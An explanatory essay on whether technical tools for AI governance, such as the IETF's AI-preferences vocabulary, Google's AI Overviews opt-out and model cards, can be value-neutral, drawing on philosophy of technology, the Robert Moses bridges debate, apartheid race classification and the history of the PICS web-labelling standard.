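# Can technical infrastructure for AI governance be value-neutral?

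## What is AI governance infrastructure, and what would make it neutral?

AI governance infrastructure is the shared formats, software and templates that people use to express, test or record rules and wishes about artificial intelligence. A news site uses a shared format to tell AI companies what they may do with its articles. A laboratory uses shared testing software to score a model, and fills in a template that describes the model to anyone who wants to build on it. The makers of these tools often call them neutral, meaning roughly that the tool carries a message or takes a measurement and leaves value judgements to users, companies and the law. But "neutral" has several meanings, and a tool can be neutral in only some of them.

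A woman who runs a recipe website, for example, may depend on visitors from search engines. She wants her pages to appear in search results, but she doesn't want the search engine to write its own answer from her recipes, because readers who already have the answer have less reason to click. Her options depend on which distinctions other people have built into the controls available to her.

Until mid-2026, Google gave her no way to keep her text out of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, without also shrinking her listing in the ordinary results. Its controls for text snippets and image previews applied to both, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. A separate control, Google-Extended, covered the training of Google's Gemini models. In June 2026 Google began testing a dedicated switch, announced in its *New opportunities,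 control and insights for website owners*, that lets her stay in the ordinary results and out of both AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Every website in the world has had the switch since 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). Sites are included in the AI features unless their owners opt out, and the switch does not affect training, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*.

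Even this switch reflects a decision about which choices to group together. It covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, so she cannot accept AI Overviews for the visibility and refuse AI Mode. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), considered this point when it ordered Google to provide such controls. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records that several respondents asked for a separate choice for each feature. Many also wanted separate choices for training a model and for "grounding" it, which means feeding it retrieved pages as material for an answer. Google replied that Search is one integrated product. It also objected that publishers who could accept grounding and refuse training would be free-riding, since they would keep the traffic from AI products while withholding the material that makes those products possible. The CMA did not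 require the finer controls. Within search, it worried that too many options would leave publishers less able to make meaningful choices.

A common format would spare her from learning each company's switches. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet protocols, is working on one. The September 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), would let her write `search=y, ai-use=n`, and "search" would not include summaries. She could write this only because the draft has an "ai-use" category. Participants disagreed about whether it should, and Open Future (2026), a European think tank, reports that the two positions "proved to be irreconcilable" before the editors decided to keep the category.

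### Three kinds of tool

The IETF draft is a data-signalling format, which lets people who publish material online state in machine-readable form how AI companies may use it. Publishers rely on such formats, as do the operators of crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. An evaluation harness is software that gives a model test questions, reads the answers and computes scores. Developers, researchers and government testers rely on those scores to compare models or judge their risks. A model card is a short structured document describing a model, its intended uses, its tests and its limits. Its schema specifies which fields the card has and which values they may take. Companies choosing a model for a product rely on the card, as do officials checking what a developer has disclosed.

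All three are forms of technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The field is much wider than these three and includes, for example, tamper-resistant chips and methods for verifying what a model was trained on. The paper also includes translating ethical principles, legal requirements and governance objectives into concrete technical procedures or standards. Most disputes about neutrality concern this step. A law may give publishers a right to object to the use of their work, but somebody still has to decide what the objection looks like in a file, what it covers, and how a machine should interpret an empty file.

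### How the IETF and the W3C make standards

The IETF has no members. According to its guide for newcomers, anyone can join a working group by subscribing to a mailing list, without permission or an account. People take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time, and the AI Preferences Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* warns that other participants frown on claims to speak for a company or anyone else.

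Each working group has a charter that fixes its scope. The group on AI preferences, AIPREF, dates from January 2025, and the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page lists its tasks: a vocabulary for preferences, ways of attaching them to content, and a method for reconciling several statements about the same content. Technical enforcement, registries of preferences, and the auditing of AI training are out of scope. The chairs, who run the group, can enforce these limits by ruling a discussion out of order.

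The IETF works through Internet-Drafts, which anyone may publish. An individual's draft normally has that person's name in its title, while one that the group has adopted has "ietf" there instead. In spring 2026 the AIPREF list included both kinds. One of the individual drafts, "draft-madhavan-aipref-displaybasedpref", was then a candidate for adoption. A document on the IETF's website may therefore be one person's proposal. Even adoption means only that the group considers the text a reasonable place to start. Keller and Thomson's vocabulary is an adopted draft, yet it opens with a note that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". The charter had set August 2026 as the date for sending the vocabulary on for approval.

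Working groups decide by "rough consensus", which the IETF's own accounts describe a little differently. The newcomers' guide describes it as agreement by a very large majority of those who care, after the minority has had a chance to explain itself and the group has addressed its points. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, puts much less weight on numbers. In his account, the chair asks what the objections are and whether the group has truly considered them. The group must answer an objection but need not accommodate it, and if the chair judges the answer good enough, the work goes ahead over continued protest. Resnick even argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus. The procedure gives a lone engineer who has found a real flaw more power than a vote would. It also gives the chair a good deal of discretion, though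 participants can appeal.

Resnick's examples are technical. One protocol is more elegant, and another has more existing code behind it. It is harder to say what would answer an objection that a category helps search companies at the expense of publishers.

Once a group believes a draft is finished, the chairs issue a last call for comments. The draft then goes to an area director, one of the managers who oversee the working groups, and to the whole IETF for another last call. The area directors together form the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which decides whether to publish the draft. A published draft becomes an RFC, part of a permanent numbered series, but not every RFC is a standard. Resnick's, for example, is "Informational". According to *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a text on the standards track enters as a Proposed Standard and can later become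 an Internet Standard if it has at least two independent, interoperating implementations in wide use. That document is itself a draft revision of the IETF's rulebook and was still in last call within its working group in July 2026.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose standards include the web's style sheets and its accessibility guidelines, is by contrast a membership organisation. Companies, universities, public bodies and charities pay an annual fee and may then appoint people to its working groups. Outsiders can comment on drafts, and some join a group as invited experts. Groups aim for consensus, and anyone who remains opposed can lodge a formal objection that the W3C has to address. A text goes through public drafts, a candidate stage in which developers try to build what it describes, and a review by the members before it becomes a finished standard, called a Recommendation.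 The W3C also hosts community groups, which anyone can join for free, but their reports are not W3C standards.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who call a standard neutral may be talking about its designers' intentions. A tool has a *neutral aim* if its designers did not intend to favour any party or view. The CMA's requirement does not have a neutral aim, since the CMA lists a stronger bargaining position for publishers with Google among the expected benefits.

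They may instead mean that the tool has *neutral content*, which is to say that its text takes no position on a contested question. This has to be judged separately for each question, because the same document can take a position on some and not on others.

A tool has a *neutral effect* if its use gives no party or view an advantage compared with a stated alternative. Establishing this requires evidence, or at least a reasoned forecast, about how people will behave, not just evidence about intentions or wording.

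Finally, a tool comes from a *neutral process* if everyone affected can take part in making it on equal terms. Salz and Bradner describe the IETF's procedures as designed to be "fair, open, and objective", with ample opportunity for all interested parties to comment. But a process can be open without putting everyone on equal terms. For years, IETF chairs tested opinion by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. Anyone could attend and hum, but the IETF has largely given up the practice because it put remote participants at a disadvantage.

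A sentence in the AIPREF vocabulary shows that something can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. When a website has stated no preference about some use, the result is "unknown". A company may want to turn that into a yes or a no, and Keller and Thomson write, "This document takes no position on what default might be assigned." The content is therefore neutral about defaults. The aim may well be neutral too, since nothing in the text suggests that the editors wanted to help either side.

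Suppose that, out of a hundred websites, four allow AI training, six refuse it and ninety have never touched the setting. A developer that treats silence as permission can use ninety-four sites, while one that treats it as refusal can use four. The standard's wording is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends almost entirely on a choice it leaves to the developer, or to a legislature if one steps in. The working group's mailing list was open to all ninety silent owners, but people who have never touched the setting are unlikely to have taken part in a year and a half of discussion about it.

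A text can also take a side without affecting anyone's position. Under the same draft, if one statement allows a use and another disallows it, the refusal prevails unless there is some other means of resolving the conflict. On its face, this rule favours people who want to restrict use. But the draft leaves companies free to decide whether to follow preferences at all, and if every company ignored them, the rule would help nobody.

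### Neutral compared with what?

A tool favours someone if they do better with it than they would have done otherwise, so a claim that it favours them is incomplete until the alternative is specified. Having no standard is not a neutral baseline for that comparison, as the recipe site shows. Before Google's new switch existed, nobody had imposed a rule about AI summaries, but Google still decided how its summaries used the site owner's pages, and she could accept that or damage her own search listing. A standards body that declined to write a format for her, so as not to take sides, would leave that arrangement in place. Large publishers might still negotiate a licence or go to court, but those options are of little use to someone with a recipe site.

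In the CMA's proceedings, the parties compared the same requirement with different alternatives. Google compared itself with other AI companies and complained of "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The International Centre for Law and Economics, a research organisation, similarly argued that Google would need effective consent to use publishers' content for grounding, while other developers would be subject only to general copyright law. Some publishers' representatives compared the requirement with an earlier arrangement, in which websites had let Google crawl their pages only to display and link to them in search results. By that comparison, the requirement restored part of what publishers had lost. The CMA also considered Google's existing market power. It had designated Google as having "strategic market status", a legal category for firms with entrenched power in a digital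 market, and expected the requirement to make competition between Google and its rivals fairer.

None of these comparisons is absurd, and choosing one is a judgement about what the parties are entitled to. Stating the comparison does not settle that judgement, but it lets other people check a claim about effect. Compared with the controls Google offered in 2025, the opt-out switch helps publishers, who can now refuse a use that they could not refuse separately before. Several respondents asked the CMA for a rule requiring Google to get a publisher's explicit consent in advance. The switch helps Google compared with that rule, because every site whose owner has never heard of the switch stays in.

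## Can a tool or a standard carry values at all?

Anyone who says that Google's opt-out switch helps publishers, or that it helps Google, assumes that a tool can favour people. Some philosophers think this assumption is confused because only people, not the tools they use, have values. Engineers similarly see no reason to accuse a tool's makers of taking sides if the tool only provides a way to carry out a decision that someone else makes.

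### Two arguments for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that artefacts, the things people make to perform some function, contain no values. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, rejects the conclusion but reconstructs the reasoning like this:

1. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values by examining artefacts.
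3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

To support the second premise, Pitt imagines asking somebody to point to the value in the drawings for a road bridge. They might point to the clearance, but that is a distance like many others in the drawings, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the paper marks it as a value. Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career. Both points rest on Pitt's definition of a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, of a kind that moves people to act. It is hard to see how a bridge could endorse anything.

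This conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Pitt accepts that builders have values, and he need not deny that a low bridge stops tall vehicles. He could agree that neither the aim nor the effect of a tool is neutral and still hold that the tool itself contains no values. His argument therefore doesn't address a publisher's complaint that a format loses her readers, because she is objecting to the format's effect.

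Pitt also worries that people who can blame machines will stop blaming themselves. Miller replies that believing in neutrality gives people an excuse too, since arms makers say they merely supply neutral tools. He quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' devotion to work they saw as morally neutral. Pitt and Miller are describing the effects of believing or disbelieving that tools are neutral, not whether they are.

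The engineering argument comes from operating systems, the software that shares out a computer's memory and processing time among programs. In the early 1970s, a team at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hydra, the core, or "kernel", of an operating system for a machine with up to sixteen processors. *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974) lists the separation of mechanism from policy among the system's design principles. A mechanism is a means of doing something, such as switching a processor from one program to another, and a policy is a rule for deciding what to do, such as which program to run next. In Hydra, a program could use a file only if it held a "capability", an unforgeable reference to the file together with a list of permitted actions. The kernel enforced capabilities, while software written by others decided who should have them.

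As an argument for neutrality, the principle runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers can build a tool that supplies only mechanisms.
2. Such a tool leaves every policy open to the people who use it.
3. A tool that leaves every policy open favours none of them.
4. So designers can build a tool that favours no policy.

The Hydra team wanted an operating system that people could experiment with, and had no such political claim in mind. The designers of PICS, a 1990s format for labelling web pages, later applied the idea to the web. People who test AI models reason in a similar way when they call a score a measurement and leave others to decide how to use it.

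The first premise is the weak point, and the Hydra team knew it. Levin and colleagues (1975) described the kernel as composed "(almost) entirely of mechanisms". The remaining policies settled conflicts between programs competing for the same physical resources, but only as far as fairness required. Somebody still had to decide what counted as fair. Arpaci-Dusseau, Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues wrote in *Transforming Policies into Mechanisms with Infokernel* (2003) that policy and mechanism cannot be cleanly separated in practice. Even a mechanism that puts a waiting program into a queue has to put it somewhere in the queue. They also quote the Hydra team's admission that excluding certain policies from the kernel is itself a policy.

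The principle is still quite useful as a matter of degree. The Hydra designers left the notion of "ownership" out of the kernel because building it in would have prevented others from constructing some kinds of secure system. Omitting it did leave more options open, but the team also had to decide who would choose among them. They wanted to leave complex decisions to "the person who should make them", meaning the designer of the next layer of software, though ordinary users of the machine might have preferred someone else.

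### Costs and designed-in values

Even when a tool allows two policies, one can require much more time or resources than the other. Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues describe a file system that prefers to put large files on the fastest part of a disk. A program can get a small file placed there by padding it until it counts as large, but this takes extra time and space, so most programs will presumably not do it.

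Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, bases an argument against neutrality on drawbacks of this kind. He defines neutrality differently from Pitt, as roughly the claim that a new technology can have bad effects on balance only if its users want something that deserves condemnation. He argues that this is false, because a technology can change the benefits and drawbacks of people's options in ways that lead decent people to do harm.

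Suppose ten AI companies each crawl the same small public archive monthly and could switch to crawling it daily. Fresher pages would be worth $2 a day to each company, but daily crawling costs $3 a day in staff time. Each company that crawls daily also slows the archive's server, which costs all ten companies 30 cents a day each in failed downloads. None of them switches, because the first to do so would lose $1.30 a day. Then somebody releases a free tool that cuts the staff cost to $1 a day. Now each company gains 70 cents a day by switching, whatever the others do. Once all ten have switched, each gets $2 a day of benefit but spends $1 on staff time and loses $3 to failed downloads. Each company is now $2 a day worse off than before the tool existed, and the archive's human visitors are worse off too.

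None of these companies wanted to hurt anyone. Pitt could correctly reply that they still chose to crawl. But the tool's author could have foreseen that choice, and could perhaps have changed it by setting a slower default crawling rate. Morrow also argues that technologies can encourage short-sighted behaviour, since people tend to give too little weight to later benefits. His argument shows that a tool can have harmful effects even when its users mean no harm. Whether a particular tool does so depends on the numbers, which are harder to get for real tools than for this example.

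Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, consider cases in which designers did have a value in mind, contrasting a knife with a sea dike. A knife's function is to cut, and whatever makes the cutting worthwhile, such as a meal, lies outside the knife. A dike's function is to protect people from flooding, and it is hard to describe that function without mentioning safety. This answers Pitt's challenge, because someone who understood what a dike was for could easily identify its value, even though inspecting it stone by stone would not reveal any safety in it.

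Miller proposes a more general criterion. An artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, if certain physical features are necessary for performing that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. His examples include city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them. A council might say that the bars are armrests, which help people with bad knees to stand up. If that justification is reasonable, the bench doesn't meet the criterion, but it could still embody a value, because Miller's conditions are sufficient and not necessary. The criterion will seldom show that a technical standard embodies a value, because engineers can nearly always give a reasonable justification for a category or a default.

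In another respect, standards are easier cases than benches. Pitt's challenge was to point to the value, which is easier in a standard because it consists largely of sentences. The text of the IETF draft, for example, states a preference for refusals over permissions. Miller makes a similar point about design documents, some of which name the values that guided the work. The documents for one computer game that taught girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity.

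### The Long Island bridges

The best-known example in this debate, which Pitt's bridge drawings were meant to answer, comes from Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner described some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, the landscaped roads that New Yorkers took to the beaches. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built that way to keep buses off the parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers depended more on public transport than others did, so they would have had trouble reaching Jones Beach.

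Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces Caro's evidence for the motive to two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who noticed decades later how low the bridges were and measured one at eleven feet.

Joerges also offers an innocent explanation for the low bridges. American parkways routinely excluded buses and trucks, under a rule dating back to nineteenth-century carriage drives. The only exception he knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could therefore hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, and higher bridges would have cost a great deal of money to make room for vehicles that were banned anyway. People could also reach the coast without the parkways, because Long Island had a railway and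 a dense network of ordinary roads. Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist", like practically everyone in the East Coast establishment of the time, and mentions that Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach.

Later evidence complicates both versions. Thomas Campanella's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017) compares the Southern State Parkway, the first part of the route to Jones Beach, with similar roads of the same period north of the city. Clearances averaged 2.73 metres on Moses's parkway, 3.08 on the Hutchinson River Parkway and 3.13 on the Saw Mill, according to Campanella's figures as reproduced in The Daily Parker's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017). Buses were unwelcome on all three, so the general ban can't explain why Moses built his bridges 35 to 40 centimetres lower. Campanella concludes that Shapiro was apparently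 right. However, a Manhattan Institute article cites a bus timetable from summer 1937 that lists several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. The article adds that most of the people whom low bridges might have excluded in those years were working-class whites.

The measurements make it more likely that Moses wanted to keep buses off his road, but they can't show whether racism was his motive. The timetable casts doubt on the story's claim that the bridges kept bus passengers from the beach.

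Even if Winner's clearest example of a designer deliberately building exclusion into a structure is wrong, his argument does not rest entirely on intent. His essay also describes the mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. The machines cost more than $50,000 each and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner cites an estimate of 32,000 lost jobs. He found that researchers and large growers had worked on the problems that mattered to them, without plotting this outcome.

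Neither Morrow's argument nor the comparison of the knife and the dike depends on the Moses story. Miller relied more heavily on the bridges, as proof that values can outlast the society that held them, and he treated the story as true for the sake of argument. But his second example is undisputed. The New York subway has many staircases and few lifts, and making it accessible to disabled passengers would mean digging up much of it. The barrier remains regardless of what, if anything, the original engineers thought about disability.

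Joerges's own theory poses a harder challenge. He argues that the power of built things lies in the rules about who may use them, and that their shape alone rarely controls much. The parkway ban kept buses out and would have done so whatever the height of the bridges. This argument has some force for AI standards, because a website's statement that it refuses AI training does nothing unless companies respect it or a court makes them. But a court enforcing that statement can enforce only what the format allowed the website's owner to state, so the format still determines much of the legal rule's content.

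### Standards and the people who don't fit them

Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology, have looked closely at standards, forms and filing systems. In her 1999 essay *The Ethnography of Infrastructure*, Susan Leigh Star argued that infrastructure is a relation between a system and particular people. The stairs that let most visitors into a building are a barrier to a person in a wheelchair. People have little reason to notice a system that serves them well, and it becomes visible when it breaks down or shuts somebody out.

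In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to testing AI models. They cite research showing that speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for each unit of useful output, an extra cost that testers working in English never encounter. They also describe a 2025 international testing exercise, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, for which Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published record contains no sign that Kenya ran any models. Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have repeated the tests alone. But a team that has to hand its tasks to someone else can't take computers for granted the way a team that already controls them can.

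Star's idea helps explain why honest engineers describe their own tools as neutral. They are usually among the people the tools suit. The idea can't show that every complaint is sound, since people a system serves badly may be mistaken about the cause.

In *Sorting Things Out*, also from 1999, Geoffrey Bowker and Star argue that every category in a classification system gives weight to one point of view and silences another. They don't consider this scandalous, because nobody can keep records without categories. Their starkest example is apartheid South Africa.

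South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to assign each resident a race. A white person was someone who obviously looked white or whom people generally accepted as white. A "native" was a member of an African people, or someone generally accepted as one. The Act defined a coloured person as anyone who was neither. This residual category, like "other" on a form, grouped people who had little in common, among them Cape families of mixed descent, Malay Muslims, Indians and Chinese. When the government later divided the category into subgroups, it needed another residual category, which it named "other coloured".

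The entry in the register determined where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools would take their children. Officials had to apply vague definitions to individual people, and some resorted to folk tests, such as pushing a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it fell out. Bowker and Star describe the case of Sandra Laing, who was born in 1955 to two officially white parents. After complaints about her appearance, her boarding school sent her home in 1966 and the authorities reclassified her as coloured. In 1967 Parliament changed the law to give more weight to descent, and she was officially white again. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the way a classification can twist the life of somebody who doesn't fit it.

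Pitt would rightly say that the racism belonged to the politicians and voters who supported apartheid. Someone who separates mechanism from policy might add that the register only recorded race, while other laws imposed the consequences. But officials could enforce those laws because the register held exactly one race for every person. A register that allowed blanks or several entries would have been far less useful for segregation. The case shows how much a law's effect on a person can depend on the fields in a record, but it can't show that well-meaning designers do comparable damage, because the men who designed this register intended to segregate people.

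Philip Agre's 1994 essay *Surveillance and Capture* deals with systems that need no hostile intent. Before a computer can track an activity, somebody has to divide it into units and name them, which produces what Agre calls a "grammar of action". People then have to organise their work around these units so that the computer can track it. Imagine a courier whose handheld device has three options: "delivered", "refused" and "nobody home". If she goes back in the evening because a customer is ill, no option covers this. She can enter something slightly false or stop doing favours. Either way, the company's reports will contain no favours, and a manager who reads them may conclude that couriers have time to spare.

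Google's single switch puts the owner of the recipe site in a similar position. If she wants AI Overviews but not AI Mode, a later count of opt-outs won't show that preference. A free-text box would let her say exactly what she wants, but companies might interpret the same sentence differently, and she would lose the predictable treatment that made a shared format attractive. Machines need a fixed list of options to act on people's wishes uniformly. Which wishes to include is a separate decision, and the group making it can get it wrong.

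In their 2010 review *A World of Standards but Not a Standard World*, Stefan Timmermans and Steven Epstein describe how much work standards take. People negotiate them, often over years, and the people who then have to apply them commonly adapt them to local conditions, ignore parts of them or fight them. Epstein had earlier studied such a fight in American medicine, where researchers often treated the adult white man as the standard human subject. In 1977 the US drug regulator advised companies to leave women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials. This was meant to be protective, but it also meant doctors knew less about how new drugs worked in women. After a long campaign by women's health advocates and their allies, the regulator reversed its advice in 1993, and Congress required clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and members of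 minorities.

So nobody can infer a standard's effect from its text alone. A one-sided rule may have little effect if the people who should apply it work around it. If a powerful company or a court adopts a rule, even an innocuous one may have a large effect.

### Is it trivial to say that everything embeds values?

Pitt has an answer to all these examples. Richard Rudner had argued in 1953 that scientists can't decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose engineers have a trusted method of casting concrete ceilings, and somebody proposes a much cheaper one. How sure they must be that it is safe depends on how much they care about safety compared with money. Pitt accepts that the finished ceiling reflects this judgement. But he argues that every human decision reflects some such judgement, so "technology is value-laden" means only that people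 made decisions.

Miller replies that decisions about technology are special because they last. His evidence includes the computers that controlled America's nuclear weapons, which in 2016 still dated from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks. Organisations hesitate to replace such systems, partly because the people who understood them have left. A widely adopted data format could be just as hard to change, since publishers and crawler operators would have to switch together. Durability is a good reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't help identify which choices need care, because a trivial choice, such as a ceiling's colour, may last as long as an important one, such as its strength.

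Pitt has a point. If every possible format embeds values, telling a standards group that its draft embeds them gives the group nothing to change. The claim becomes informative when the critic can identify a specific design choice, an alternative the designers could have adopted, and someone who gains or loses by the difference.

Many choices fail this test, as they should. The editors of the IETF vocabulary could have had site owners write `search:y` instead of `search=y`, but no publisher or AI company would be noticeably better or worse off. Google's single switch passes the test because the separate controls that respondents proposed to the CMA are a real alternative, and the choice between them affects people differently. Site owners who want only one of the two AI features lose by Google's decision, while Google gains, and owners who would be confused by a longer list of options may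 gain too.

The same test makes the dispute over Moses easier to settle, because a historian could apply it without knowing how he felt about anyone. The choice was how much clearance to give the bridges, and the parkways north of the city, where the clearance was 35 or 40 centimetres greater, supply a real alternative. The lower clearance perhaps harmed nobody while the ban on buses stood and other roads led to the beach. But if the state had lifted the ban, and if buses of the day fitted under the higher bridges, the lower ones would have denied bus passengers a faster route.

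The requirement of a real alternative keeps designers from being judged against an impossible one, such as a vocabulary that is short enough for everyone to learn and also has a word for every wish. The best evidence that an alternative is real is a working system or a detailed proposal made at the time. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet because it calls for evidence about what people do with a tool, and a critic without that evidence has only a hypothesis. Designers who have never heard of anyone their system disadvantages should not be too reassured either, since, if Star is right, the people a system suits are badly placed to notice the people it disadvantages.

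A tool can leave some people worse off without being unjust. Every improvement in spam filters, for example, hurts people who send junk mail. The filter's effect is not neutral, because someone can name the choice, the alternative and the losers, but most people with an email account are glad to have it.

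## What happened to web standards that promised neutrality?

Nearly everyone agrees about junk mail, so spam filters cause few political arguments, but people agree much less about which web pages a child should see. In 1995 several governments wanted to restrict what people could publish online, and in 1996 the US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 1997. By then the W3C had produced a technical alternative, the first of four standards whose defenders argued that the technology left the contested decisions to others.

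### PICS

The Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) is a format for labelling web pages, so that software can block some pages for some readers. Two of its designers, Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, compared it to a rule about where on a package a label goes and in what font, with no rule about what the label says. (These are Paul Resnick and James Miller, not the Resnick who wrote about humming at the IETF or the philosopher Boaz Miller.) One of their sample labels looks like this, with capitals in place of two web addresses:

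```
(PICS-1.1 "ADDRESS-OF-RATING-SERVICE" labels
 on "1994.11.05T08:15-0500"
 until "1995.12.31T23:59-0000"
 for "ADDRESS-OF-PAGE"
 by "John Doe"
 ratings (l 3 s 2 v 0))
```

John Doe has given the page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. Each rating service has its own scale, so the label begins with the address of the service whose scale he used. That service publishes a file, also in a standard format, listing its categories and describing each level. Filtering software uses the file to create controls, such as a slider for language with a description at each notch. If a father sets that slider to 2, the software blocks this page for his daughter. She can read it if he sets the slider to 3 and allows at least 2 for sex.

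Publishers could put labels in their own pages or have their web servers send the labels with the pages. Other people could also label a page by storing the label on a separate server called a label bureau. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, for example, could label neo-Nazi sites without their owners' cooperation.

Resnick's *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ* (1999) later divided filtering into six jobs: choosing a vocabulary, assigning labels, distributing them, writing the filter, setting its rules and running it. PICS did none of these jobs itself and allowed a different organisation to do each one. A church group, for example, could recommend filtering rules to parents without labelling pages or writing software.

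PICS separated mechanism from policy, as the Hydra team did in operating systems, but with a political claim attached. W3C's *Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS)* stated that PICS could remain "value-neutral by refusing to endorse any particular labeling vocabulary", but warned site owners that they would "not have that luxury". Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and director of the W3C, made a slightly weaker claim. He wrote in *Filtering and Censorship* (1997) that PICS left policy to others as far as it could, but tended to favour cultural diversity and freedom of speech because anybody could create a rating system.

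The PICS specification was neutral about the content that worried parents. It didn't treat sex as worse than violence, or either of them as bad. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig accepted this but still objected to PICS. In *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* (1997), he wrote that PICS would support the Nazi Party as readily as the Jewish Defense League, and he called it "the devil".

In *What Things Regulate Speech*, Lessig (1998) called PICS horizontally neutral because the Christian right and the atheist left could each have a rating system. He also called it vertically neutral because somebody could install the filter at any point between the publisher and the reader, such as on a family's computer, in an office network, at an internet provider or, in principle, at a national border. Lessig saw no reason to be neutral about where the filter was installed. Free speech principles allow a reader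 to filter her own reading but don't allow a government to do it for her, so a tool that serves both equally well ignores a distinction those principles require.

Filters further up the chain could also be invisible. If a search engine used PICS labels to drop pages from its results, a reader who had never turned on a filter would have no sign that anything was missing. Lessig, citing the law professor Jonathan Weinberg, reports that the designers considered having such filters notify readers and rejected the idea. That choice disadvantaged readers who would want to know that somebody had filtered their results.

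Lessig's own proposal was narrower. Sites would have to check visitors' ages before showing sexual material that states could already legally keep from children, and visitors could prove their age with a cheap digital certificate that did not reveal their names. A censor could not easily use this system to block criticism of the Chinese government, because it sorted readers by age and did not require anyone to label the rest of the web.

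Resnick conceded that easier controls would mean more controls, since people consume more of anything when its price drops. But he thought central authorities had the least to gain from a common format. A government with a national firewall needs only a list of banned addresses, and a single supplier can provide the whole system. Parents benefit more because they can combine one organisation's labels with another's software. Resnick therefore expected individual controls to replace some central ones, though he did not know how many. He also admitted that compulsory filtering based on labels from outside government would have been hard to impose without PICS.

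Lessig replied to this defence that a market in labels would make them cheap enough for China, IBM and every local school board to buy. Both men were forecasting the price of labels and who would buy them, neither of which the specification could determine.

Resnick thought that licensing PICS only for acceptable uses would have undercut the technology's "neutrality" and appeal. He also thought it would have made the W3C decide who deserved to use PICS, which it was not competent to do. In *The ILPN talks with Professor Lawrence Lessig about PICS, Online Free Speech* (Marshall, 1997), Lessig suggested a less drastic option, which was for the W3C to at least require filtering to be visible.

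In June 1998 some of the people responsible for PICS moved towards that position. In *Statement on the Intent and Use of PICS*, Reagle and Weitzner (1998) published guidelines that Berners-Lee, Resnick and Miller also signed. They said that authors should decide whether to label their own pages, that rating services should disclose their criteria, and that readers should be told when a filter blocks a page and, ideally, whether the filter is in their browser or on someone else's machine. But these were recommendations, and the note had "no official W3C standing".

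The Australian campaigner Irene Graham (1998), in *PICS Debate, September 1998*, thought this was far too late. She pointed out that the project's technical charter of September 1995 had already mentioned filtering "somewhere in the network", and that Resnick and Miller had revised their article to say that governments might want to block foreign material. According to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Internet Content Rating and Labelling Systems* (2001), authorities in Australia and an industry body in Britain considered making ratings compulsory in 1996 and 1997, but neither country did so.

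Speaking for himself, Joseph Reagle, the W3C's former policy analyst, told Graham that the idea of neutral technology has a "blind spot" because it assumes that a legitimate political process has already set the policy the technology carries out. If a government is corrupt or violates people's rights, he said, the technology becomes part of how policy is made and is no longer neutral. He still thought the W3C was in no position to judge which governments were legitimate.

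#### The missing vocabularies

Dozens of rating systems were supposed to compete, but Salon (1997) counted only three in July 1997. Only two of them were for sites that rated themselves, according to American Journalism Review's *Ratings for news sites?* (1997). One was SafeSurf, whose categories included "homosexual themes". The other was RSACi, created by a council set up to rate video games. It rated sex, nudity, violence and language from 0 to 4, and calling a police officer a "pig" earned a 3 for language. Microsoft included RSACi with Internet Explorer, so most parents who tried a PICS filter would have seen RSACi's categories first.

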